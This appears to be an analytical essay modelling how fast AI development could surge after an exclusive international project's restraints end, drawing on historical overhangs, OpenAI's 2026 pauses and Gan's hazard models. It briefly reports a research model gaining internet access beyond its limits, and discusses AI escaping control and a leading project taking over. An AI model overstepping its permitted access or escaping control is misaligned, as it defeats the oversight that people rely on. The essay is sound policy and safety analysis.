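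The evidence about ideas is the weakest. Every measurement of algorithmic progress comes from years when compute was growing fast and the best-equipped companies could try whatever they liked. None of these measurements shows what thousands of capable researchers would discover over five or ten years if only one body could test ideas at the frontier and it kept the results to itself.

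## What happened when other restraints ended

Nobody has yet lifted a long, compulsory restraint on frontier AI, so most evidence about what happens afterwards comes from other technologies and trades. Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases of overhang in other technologies and found no good example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, December 2023).

### Several hundred graphs and a jet-powered car

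To count as an overhang, a case had to begin with a halt caused by something outside the technology, such as a war or a law. A key input, such as engines for cars or chips for AI, had to keep improving during the halt. After the halt, progress had to be unusually fast until it returned to its old trend, and the improved input had to be the cause.

Heninger looked for this pattern in two collections, which together supplied several hundred graphs. One was the Performance Curve Database. It has 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and production volume. The other was a set of 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological jumps. Heninger also considered products that governments had banned and later legalised.

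The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody broke it again until 1947, and there was no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a car with a jet engine broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, almost reached the pre-war trend, and then stalled again. Heninger notes that few people were trying and that even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and progress might have been smoother.

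Progress in optical cables halted and then jumped, but the halt had a technical cause. Engineers needed three design changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, so the step took longer than usual and brought a larger gain. Heninger excludes such cases because they are not precedents for a halt caused by policy. The same rule would exclude OpenAI's two-year failure to scale up pretraining, which, according to gw, ended in a burst of progress in 2026. But a halt with a technical cause can still show how fast developers use what they have accumulated, as long as the burst does not come mainly from the breakthrough that ended the halt.

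American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, meets the definition better. American industry became much more efficient during those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol at scale. Heninger could not find usable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Across several hundred graphs, Heninger found many pauses with similar or slower growth afterwards. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Heninger does not say how many of the pauses came from outside and left the input free to improve, and only those could have produced an overhang. Two cases in the study roughly qualify. The land speed record partly caught up, and there is too little data to judge Prohibition.

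Heninger offers several explanations for the shortage of examples. Some resemble the sceptics' arguments about investors, skilled people and demand for the input, and another is that restraints rarely end completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar in 1975 replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. If an exclusive AI project ended in the same way, outsiders would at first regain only part of their freedom.

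Heninger also cites expectations about nuclear power, whose costs fell steadily in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would return costs to their 1960s level. Even they do not expect costs to catch up with the old trend, which would by now have produced a millionfold fall. These expectations are untested, because nobody has loosened the rules.

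Heninger concludes that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump. In all these cases, the technology stopped advancing for everyone, or for everyone in one country. No single organisation kept improving it while the rest waited.

### Warships between the world wars

A reader of the study suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case. The treaty limited the fleets of the main naval powers and almost stopped the building of battleships until it lapsed in 1936. Meanwhile, aircraft, the input that made aircraft carriers so powerful, kept improving. The United States entered World War II with seven large carriers and built 27 more. According to figures the reader cited, the American navy's total tonnage grew from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

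Heninger then examined tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show catch-up by the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not by the other great powers. A specialist in naval history persuaded Heninger not to trust these figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger could not find figures for the period that were accurate even to within a factor of two.

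Better figures might not help much, because a navy's size depends mainly on how threatened its government feels. The specialist argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that without the war it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945, even if there had never been a treaty. So the building boom is poor evidence that the treaty's limits led to a surge once they ended.

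The naval treaty case is more useful as a warning about collapse. The treaty system broke down as the powers prepared for war, and the same rivalry then led them to spend enormous sums on ships. If fear of a rival broke up an exclusive AI project, governments might spend on AI in the same way, and outsiders could advance quickly even if little overhang had built up. A planned opening in peacetime would not bring that extra money.

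The naval powers had also found ways around the limits while the treaty lasted. American designers got more performance out of each ton, Britain used a loophole, and Italy misreported the weight of its ships. AI companies outside the project would have similar reasons to improve whatever a compute threshold did not measure.

### Steam engines after 1800

James Watt's steam engine patent resembles an exclusive phase more closely than a pause does, because one firm controlled the best version of a technology and its right had a known end date. In 1769 Watt patented the separate condenser, which greatly reduced the coal an engine needed, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Other builders could still make the older Newcomen engine. Watt's partnership with Matthew Boulton accounted for fewer than 500 of the about 2,200 steam engines that historians have traced from eighteenth-century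 Britain.

Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, describe an explosion in steam power after Watt's patent expired. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year over the next three decades. The series that Crafts (2003) uses in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* gives similar numbers, but it shows no explosion in percentage growth.

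| Period | Steam horsepower at start and end | Average added each year | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 5,000 to 35,000 | 750 | 5.0% |
| 1800–1830 | 35,000 to 160,000 | 4,200 | 5.2% |
| 1830–1870 | 160,000 to 2,060,000 | 47,500 | 6.6% |

If steam power had kept growing at its earlier rate, Britain would have had about 151,000 horsepower in 1830, only 6% less than the estimate in the table. Crafts finds that steam power per worker grew slightly more slowly after the patent expired than before, at 3.9% a year instead of 4.3%. Growth did accelerate after 1830, but the patent had expired a generation earlier.

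These figures could miss a jump in 1801 or a somewhat faster rise by 1830. According to Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, the estimate for 1800 is secure, but historians worked out the later path partly from factory inspectors' returns, which began only in 1838 and covered only textile mills until 1860. Bottomley's count of engines in Suffolk suggests that manufacturers used much more steam power than the usual estimates allow.

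Fuel efficiency records show the timing better. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) examines the mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive and Boulton and Watt had charged a third of the fuel savings as a royalty. Once the royalties stopped, the mine owners were content with the extra money, and their engines improved little for about eleven years. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing monthly reports on how each engine worked and how much it pumped for its coal. Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf installed engines that used high-pressure steam, other engineers copied and adjusted them, and efficiency rose quickly. At one mine, three engines did 8 to 13 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal in 1811 and 30 to 45 million by 1827.

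Watt's rivals acted when his patent expired in 1800. Orders from Cornwall to Boulton and Watt then stopped completely. But Boldrin and Levine report that the firm's total orders rose and that it kept its prices up, since many competitors sold cheaper but poorer engines.

Historians also disagree about how much the patent had held back. Boldrin and Levine argue that Trevithick, Woolf and others had developed improvements earlier but left them unused until it was safe to sell them. Nuvolari agrees that the patent badly slowed innovation. But in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), Selgin and Turner attribute the late arrival of high-pressure engines to other causes, including a widespread belief that they were too dangerous. They think the patent may even have hastened these engines, because Trevithick was looking for a design that did not infringe it. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay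 the industrial revolution?* adds archival evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology. If these two papers are right, fewer improvements were waiting for the patent to end in 1800 than the popular story implies.

On either account, rivals had better ideas but no equivalent of cheaper chips. Crafts observes that steam had nothing like Moore's law, the long, rapid improvement in computer chips. A horsepower of steam capacity cost £56 in 1800 and £60 in 1830. The case is therefore a fair test of whether stored-up ideas cause a jump by themselves, but we can learn little from it about what happens when hardware has accumulated too. The Cornish delay also suggests that outsiders' progress after an opening might depend on whether they share their results.

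### Clothing exports after January 2005

The end of import quotas on textiles and clothing had a much faster effect. From 1974 the Multifiber Arrangement let importing countries restrict how much they bought from each exporter. A later agreement removed the quotas in four stages between 1995 and 2005. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The first three stages took effect for China together in 2002, and the last on 1 January 2005.

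Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott (2007), in *China's Experience Under the Multifiber Arrangement (MFA)*, found that the quotas had restricted China more than other countries. When the last quotas ended, China's exports surged and those of nearly all other regions fell. The published version, *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement*, distinguishes between all the goods in each stage of quota removal and those for which the quotas had been limiting China's exports.

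| Stage of quota removal | Rise in China's exports, all goods in the stage | Rise for goods that had been at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | No such goods |
| Second | 32% | 825% |
| Third | 305% | 322% |
| Fourth (2005) | 271% | 330% |

A rise of 330% means the quantity more than quadrupled. Prices also moved quickly. Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, found that the prices of Chinese goods that had been under American quotas fell by 38% in 2005, while the prices of unrestricted goods changed little. They describe the end of the quotas as abrupt and fully anticipated.

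The end of the quotas was abrupt even though governments had spread it over ten years. The first stage included no goods whose quotas had limited China, and the second seems to have included few, since an 825% rise in those goods left the stage's total only 32% higher. Most of the restraint remained until the later stages. A gradual opening for AI could fail in the same way if the early steps allowed only things that outsiders did not want to do.

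In *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, Khandelwal, Schott and Wei found that the surge in exports and the fall in prices after the quotas ended both came mainly from new exporters, rather than from growth by firms that had held quotas. They infer that officials had not given the quotas to the most productive firms. Similarly, the companies with permits for large training runs under an exclusive AI project might not be the ones that would advance fastest once nobody needed a permit.

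In mid-2005 the United States put temporary caps on some Chinese products, and new quotas applied from 2006 to 2008. This supports Heninger's view that governments rarely remove a restraint for good, but the new limits came only after the surge had begun.

Chinese firms were making more of a familiar product, so exports could quadruple without any new discoveries. The nearest parallel in AI is many companies reproducing what the exclusive body has already achieved. The end of the quotas is therefore weak evidence that outsiders would quickly go further than that body. AI companies would probably also take longer to catch up than clothing firms took to expand, because a frontier data centre is much harder to set up than a clothing factory. A company that already had enough chips would not face that delay.

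### Whether the key input kept improving

Jet engines improved during the halt in land speed records because air forces and airlines paid for them. Chinese clothing firms could buy better machines and hire experienced workers throughout the quota years because they also sold to customers the quotas didn't cover. Speed records and clothing exports both rose quickly when these restraints ended. The cost of steam capacity did not fall, and steam power grew after 1800 at about its old rate. Three such different cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a surge follows a restraint when other buyers have kept paying for the input.

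If an exclusive phase began soon and did not restrict other uses of AI chips, the land speed record would be a better guide than steam, because Epoch AI estimates that frontier research takes only a minority of the world's AI compute. The comparison is imperfect, since AI is a major market for graphics chips, whereas record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines. For that reason, Heninger thought chip progress would slow during an AI pause.

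None of these cases has all the features that would matter for frontier AI: an input that improves quickly, one organisation that stays ahead, and a product that can help to improve itself. AI systems that do research could make the response to the end of a restraint faster than in any of these cases. But competitors might also need months to complete a training run, a delay that the clothing exporters and the driver of the jet car did not face.

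### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI briefly paused some of its frontier AI work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

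Eleven days is too short for much overhang to accumulate. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by about 3% in eleven days. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, that adds about another 3%. Even if OpenAI had immediately made full use of both, it would have had the equivalent of about 7% more compute than when it stopped. That effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

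The pauses were also too narrow to test the sceptics' case. OpenAI chose to stop and could decide when to restart. It had no reason to cancel chip orders, the pauses were too short for its engineers to lose their skills, and its competitors did not have to stop. During an exclusive phase, an outside company would be shut out for years, and its investors might doubt that the exclusion would ever end.

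OpenAI's halt ended in October with tighter rules than before, as the recombinant DNA halt had. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. But a company's decision after eleven days is weak evidence of what governments would do after ten years, with outside developers pressing them to lift every limit.

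## How fast development could go after the opening, and whether speed adds danger

Past restraints on steam engines and clothing factories are a poor guide to how fast AI would improve once AI does the research, because those technologies could not design their own successors. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the clearest attempt to calculate this speed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November 2026. Gan models one company that halts development and then resumes. The model gives a formula for how much faster the company goes afterwards, and a way to work out whether the extra speed makes a catastrophe more likely. Both results need adjusting for an exclusive phase because the model describes a pause.

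### How research speed depends on compute

The model covers one stretch of progress. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Gan measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It rises at this speed:

speed = *φ*(*F*) × (research compute)^*ε*

Here *φ*(*F*) is the research productivity of the company's current models, meaning how fast they advance AI research with a given amount of compute. The exponent *ε* is the research elasticity.

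Better models and more chips both speed up research. In Gan's scenario, the models at the end do research ten times as fast as those at the start with the same compute. The company's compute also grows eightfold, which multiplies the speed by about 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.5. Research is therefore about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, and the company covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months.

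For these inputs, Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that the elasticity is 0.5, and that the whole stretch takes 18 months at full speed. The 18-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, whose own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months. The forecasters also leave a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 3.6 years, or more than 15.5 years in the most cautious forecast. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a quadrupling each year. The world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly in 2025, tripling over the year.

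### How a halt shortens the work that follows

Because *φ* depends only on how capable the current models are, the research effort needed to get from 0 to 1 is the same whenever the company starts. A halt changes only how quickly the company can supply that effort. Its monthly effort is its research compute raised to the power *ε*, so if compute grows at rate *G*, monthly effort grows at rate *γ* = *εG*. A company that finishes in *T*₀ months without a halt supplies total effort proportional to e^(*γT*₀) − 1.

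Now suppose the company halts at the start, and its compute grows *R*-fold before it resumes. It then begins with *R*^*ε* times as much effort each month. The time it needs after the halt, *T*, satisfies

*R*^*ε* × (e^(*γT*) − 1) = e^(*γT*₀) − 1

which gives

*T* = (1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (e^(*γT*₀) − 1) / *R*^*ε*]

With Gan's inputs, compute quadruples every year, so monthly effort doubles every year. The 18 months at full speed then require 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of effort. With *T* in years, the formula becomes *T* = log₂(1 + 1.83/√*R*). After a 12-month halt, compute is four times as large and √*R* is 2, so *T* is log₂(1.91), or about 11 months. The company finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the halt.

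Gan does not calculate longer halts. The five-year figures are calculated here from the same formula. After five years compute has grown 1,024-fold and √*R* is 32, so the 18 months shrink to about one month. With an elasticity of 0.7, close to Davidson's figure, they shrink to about ten days. If compute does not grow during the halt, *R* is 1 and the work still takes 18 months, however long the company has waited. (Even that assumes compute starts growing again when work resumes. With a fixed number of chips throughout, it would take about 32 months.)

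The next table shows how the result depends on how fast compute grows during the halt. In every row, compute goes back to doubling every six months once the halt ends.

| Growth of compute during the halt | Time needed, elasticity 0.5 | Time needed, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 11 months |
| 4-fold (one year at Gan's rate) | 11 months | 10 months |
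| 243-fold (five years at the 2025 rate) | 2 months | 26 days |
| 1,024-fold (five years at Gan's rate) | 29 days | 10 days |

The threefold row best fits an exclusive phase in which demand for chips weakens. If the world's spending on AI chips stayed flat and the exclusive body took half of each year's output, the outsiders' stock would roughly triple in five years. They would then still need about a year to finish. They could finish in a month only if their compute had grown a thousandfold, which would require a huge market for permitted AI services. So how fast development goes after the opening depends less on how long the phase lasts than on how many chips outsiders own by the end.

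Gan's formula also gives somewhat slower explosions than Davidson's method in the Forethought essay, which divides the original duration by the speedup from extra compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, a thousandfold increase in compute makes research 128 times as fast, so Davidson's method shortens 18 months to about four days, compared with ten under Gan's formula. Davidson's method counts some growth twice, because a company that took 18 months would have gained many more chips along the way, while one that finishes in a few days has only the chips it starts with.

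Even ten days is probably too short, because the formula has no lower limit and leaves out experiments and training runs that more chips can't shorten. The result also depends on the assumption of an 18-month stretch. If the stretch would have taken 36 months at full speed, it would still take about 26 months after a one-year halt and three and a half months after a five-year halt.

In other ways outsiders might go faster than the formula predicts. Gan's company does no capability research while it waits, so it resumes with no stored-up methods, whereas outsiders in an exclusive phase could begin with a backlog of them. MacAskill's rules could leave outsiders close to the start of Gan's scale. But under MAGIC's stricter limit they might begin below it and would first have to build up to that level, which Gan's 18 months do not include.

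### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

Faster progress isn't necessarily more dangerous, because people also face danger while they wait. State hazard is the danger that builds up the longer developers stay at one capability level. A company that runs a powerful model for two years gives it twice as many chances to do serious harm as a company that runs it for one. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a higher level, when developers train a model whose properties nobody yet knows.

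Bostrom's 2014 work distinguishes dangers that accumulate over time from dangers that come with a single step. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example of the former and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of the latter. Delaying superintelligence postpones that step but adds years of exposure to other dangers that could destroy civilisation.

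In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If people must pass through a dangerous level of technology at some point, doing so quickly reduces the state hazard, which is the risk that builds up with time spent at that level.

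Gan puts both dangers into one formula:

danger per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

The state hazard is *h*, and the step hazard for each unit of capability gained is *k*. *S* is what people have learned about making AI safe, and it reduces both hazards by the same proportion. If people learn nothing, a company that goes half as fast spends twice as long at every level, which doubles its total state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same, because it still takes the same steps.

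Gan then considers a 12-month halt during which nobody learns anything about safety. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, with half the hazard coming from each kind. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.39. If the halt comes at the start, the company spends a year with a model that is still fairly safe, which adds 0.028 to the total. When it resumes, its extra chips carry it through the later, more dangerous levels faster than if it had not halted, which subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

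A later halt has a worse effect, because the company spends the year running a more dangerous model. A halt that begins in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged. By then the company is about a third of the way up the capability scale, and its current model is almost ten times as dangerous to keep running as its first. Any later halt raises the risk. Starting in month 15, for example, adds 7.7 points.

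The benefit comes from halting early and then speeding up, not from slowness itself. Gan compares the halt with a rule that limits the company to using 7.7% of its compute for capability research, so it finishes in month 30. If nobody learns anything about safety, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

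The 4.7-point reduction depends on the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the overall danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, the same halt would lower it by only about 1.2 points. Gan also tests a scenario in which development takes 36 months at full speed. There, the reduction is 2.3 points, and the halt can begin as late as month 30 without raising the risk.

In all these cases, the speed of development after the wait affects the danger much less than what people learn during it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan models this regime as a 12-month halt with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to match that estimate. Nobody has measured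 how productive safety research is, but the conclusion holds if the 8.3% figure is even roughly right.

### When danger grows faster than speed

Gan's formula assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. A company that goes twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total does not change. This seems reasonable for small changes in speed, but for large ones it leads to the strange result that going faster is safer. After a five-year halt in which nobody learned anything, the company would cover the whole stretch in a month, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 59%. With an instantaneous explosion straight after automated coding, it would fall to 50%, because state hazard would have no time to build up.

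People who worry about an overhang think that each step becomes more dangerous when developers rush it. Gan warns that, if they are right, the benefit of the early halt could disappear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this possibility with an exponent, *ζ*. If progress goes *v* times as fast, the step hazard each month is *v*^*ζ* times as large. The developers take 1/*v* as long to finish, so their total step hazard is *v*^(*ζ*−1) times as large. Going faster therefore lowers the total when *ζ* is below 1, leaves it unchanged when *ζ* is 1, and raises it when *ζ* is above 1.

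Suppose half the danger at some level is state hazard and half is step hazard, as in Gan's scenario. The table shows the total danger of passing through that level, where 100 is the danger at the original speed.

| Speed | *ζ* = 1 | *ζ* = 1.2 | *ζ* = 1.5 | *ζ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times as fast | 75 | 82 | 96 | 125 |
| 4 times as fast | 63 | 78 | 113 | 213 |
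| 16 times as fast | 53 | 90 | 203 | 803 |

A moderate speedup can be safer, while an extreme one is much more dangerous. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, going twice as fast reduces the danger slightly, but going sixteen times as fast doubles it.

After the 12-month halt, Gan's company passes through each level between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as before, and the exponent would have to be above about 1.6 to cancel the halt's benefit. After a five-year halt, the company passes through them between 12 and 32 times as fast, and an exponent of about 1.2 is enough. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance of catastrophe after the five-year halt would be about 94% instead of 59%. Gan's result is therefore fairly robust for the short halt Gan studied, but it gives little reassurance about a long exclusive phase in which outsiders accumulate chips.

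Nobody knows the true exponent. One reason to expect it to be above 1 is that some safety checks take a fixed amount of time. Suppose developers train twenty new models as capabilities rise, and people need two weeks to test each one properly. If this development takes 18 months, a new model arrives about every 27 days, which leaves enough time for testing. If it takes a month, one arrives every day and a half. People would then have to skip most of the tests or let AI do them, and that AI might not have been properly tested either.

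Other precautions work just as well when development is fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against risky biological experiments however many are under way, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. An automatic system that monitors AI models for dangerous behaviour might be more like wastewater monitoring, especially if the chips that speed up research also speed up the monitoring.

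Governments could also respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who always makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety does this, and faster progress can then lower the risk even when the exponent is above 1. But their planner adjusts policy immediately. Governments could perhaps come close to this over a decade of slightly faster growth, but not during a surge that lasted a month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also caution that their formula exaggerates how cheaply one precaution can cover many experiments at once.

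The December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive rather than zero, and may easily be high. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the paper adds that the safest rate can be finite if step hazard grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. The paper is about technology in general. Applied to AI, its argument would favour steady progress over a long halt followed by a rush, unless people learned a great deal about safety during the halt.

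### With many developers and a body that keeps advancing

Gan's model has only one company and represents rival countries only as a deadline for that company. Nobody else advances while it waits, so the most dangerous AI during the halt is the company's own fairly weak system. Waiting at the start therefore adds little risk. In an exclusive phase, by contrast, the body's systems would be more advanced than the outsiders', and the world would face the state hazard of the body's systems for as long as the phase lasted.

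That hazard could be large. Suppose the body stopped at the level Gan's company reaches in month 12.8 and stayed there for five years. In Gan's scenario, the risk of a catastrophe at that level is about 2.2% a month. If the body learned nothing about safety, the risk over the five years would be about 74%, nearly as high as for the entire full-speed run. If it learned at the rate Gan assumes for ordinary safety research, the risk would be about 23%. So even if the opening goes smoothly, an exclusive phase is safe only if the body stays at a fairly low level or uses the time well to learn about safety.

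The body's lead could also make the outsiders' later steps less dangerous. Part of the danger of a step is that nobody knows how the new model will behave, but the body would already know something about models up to its own frontier. If it gave outsiders its safety tests and methods, they could catch up quickly with much less danger on each step. In Gan's scenario, five years of ordinary safety research would remove more than 99% of the later danger if all the knowledge carried over. That estimate extrapolates the formula a long way, and some of the knowledge might not apply to models that outsiders had built differently. If the body kept its safety methods secret, outsiders would have to take the same steps faster than the body had, and without its experience.

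Sharing safety research would be difficult because it is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. If the body released a method for controlling a powerful model, it might also help outsiders build one. Once outsiders moved past the body's most capable models, its experience would help them less, and they would face the full step hazard at whatever speed their chips allowed.

Dividing the chips among more developers would slow each one down but could increase the total danger. After a five-year wait at Gan's rate of compute growth, a single developer with all the outsiders' chips would need about a month. Ten developers with equal shares would each need about three months, which would give people more time to test each model, but there would be ten times as many new models. If each developer's steps were as dangerous as the single developer's and the dangers were independent,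 the total step hazard would be ten times as large.

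## Whether many actors surging at once would be destabilizing

Dividing the outsiders' chips among ten developers would give people more time to test each new model only if the developers ignored one another. They probably wouldn't, because each would want the profits and power that come with being first and would fear that another was about to get them. So a surge by many actors could be dangerous even at a speed that a single careful developer could manage.

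### How long a rival has to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models how a follower catches up with a leader. The model also shows how much time a country would have to react to a rival's secret advance. In its scenario, two countries agree to pause while one is six months ahead, so the results need adapting before they apply to an exclusive project.

The country behind (the follower) advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress, and its own research produces only about what 1.7% of the leader's compute would. If the follower secretly breaks the pause, it initially advances quickly by copying the leader. But the closer it gets, the less there is to copy, and it has to make the remaining progress mostly through its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader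 that has halted only six months ahead.

A follower catches up faster if it breaks the pause later, because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much compute and needs 5.7 months to catch up. A country's response window is the time it has to act on a rival's secret advance.

A shorter window makes cheating more tempting. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries race and get 1 point each. Cheating therefore no longer has a higher expected score than pausing once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Reaching 32% takes more monitoring when the window is shorter.

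However, a joint pause is worth only 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 points of monitoring would expose a secret programme after 18 months on average. That gives at least a 32% chance of detection only if the window lasts at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. They could cooperate until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start cooperating if it cost twice as much.

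These dates are only an illustration, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence for their values. They also change a lot with the inputs. The main example puts the risk of catastrophe in an open race at 40%, but the rest of the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to respond is not credible at first. In that case, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

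The example also assumes that a country loses something vital as soon as its rival passes it. If instead only finishing first matters, a follower gains nothing by breaking the pause at the start, because in the model it would still finish second even if the leader waited the full three years before restarting.

Countries that are more alike have less time to respond to each other, and this general pattern is more reliable than the dates. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it copies nothing. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example.

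### When the leader keeps moving

In an exclusive phase, the international body takes the leader's place but keeps advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a formula for the gap behind a moving leader. If the leader advances at a steady speed *ν*, the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, the gap settles at (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the gap stops growing once the follower copies fast enough to keep pace.

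Suppose the outsiders' own research goes a tenth as fast as the body's during the ban, and leaks, publications and departing staff close 10.6% of the gap each month, as in Gan's model. The lead would settle at 0.9/0.106, or about eight and a half months of the body's progress. If the two sides began level, more than nine-tenths of that lead would build up in the first two years, so a longer ban would add very little. Better security would add more to the lead, which would settle at 17 months if leakage were halved.

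This is closer to a lead in knowledge than in finished AI. The ban would keep the outsiders' models further behind than their ideas.

At the opening, the outsiders' own research accelerates to a new speed *b*. If the body stops, they catch up after (1/*δ*) × ln[1 + (*ν* − *a*)/*b*] months. If it keeps going, they catch up only if *b* is greater than *ν*, after (1/*δ*) × ln[(*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *ν*)] months. The table applies these formulas to the eight-and-a-half-month lead, excluding the time needed to train new models.

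| Outsider's own research speed after the opening (the body's is 1) | Time to draw level if the body stops | Time to draw level if the body keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 9.7 months | Never |
| 1 | 6.0 months | Never, but the gap shrinks towards zero |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 | 1.6 months | 1.9 months |

An outsider would need a lot of chips to progress faster than the body. At a research elasticity of 0.5, progressing twice as fast takes four times the body's research compute, or 400 times if the outsider's AI is only a tenth as useful for research as the body's. If the outsider stole the body's models, it would immediately need only four times as much.

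MAGIC could also lose its lead if it paused because it could not prove its next design safe. It would then be in the same position as Gan's paused leader. Its response window would shrink as outsiders bought more chips, even if they obeyed every rule.

### A lead that could make the surge harmless

If the body were far enough ahead, the outsiders' speed might hardly matter, because they could surge only as far as the body allowed. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. It might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. They call this speculative because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated an intelligence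 explosion would be.

A lead helps only if the body can protect people from other developers' AI, which could escape control even if the body's own AI were much better. This protection makes a large difference in Gan's model. If two countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when the first to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, and 99% when the other keeps going until it finishes too. With a two-year pause that both obey, the figures are 7% and 79%.

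A project strong enough to contain everyone else could also refuse to let them compete. MacAskill and Hadshar say the project might give power back, for example by publishing its models, but it would be free not to. If outsiders were too weak to threaten the project, they also couldn't force it to allow competition on the date it had promised.

To reduce this danger, MacAskill and Hadshar want several democratic governments to share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. They would fix each country's share of the votes so that none could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. These rules mainly protect the members from one another. They think moving from a single ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people matters far more than expanding it to represent all eight billion.

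A lead big enough to make the opening safe could make the years before it more dangerous, because countries outside the coalition might act before seeing how it used its power. They might steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore give them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But an assurance is hard to believe if nobody could punish the coalition for breaking it.

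The AI Futures Project takes the opposite approach in Plan A, where dozens of companies share the frontier and no single project can dominate. But if the agreement failed, no leader could contain the rest.

### When the lead is small or the body dissolves

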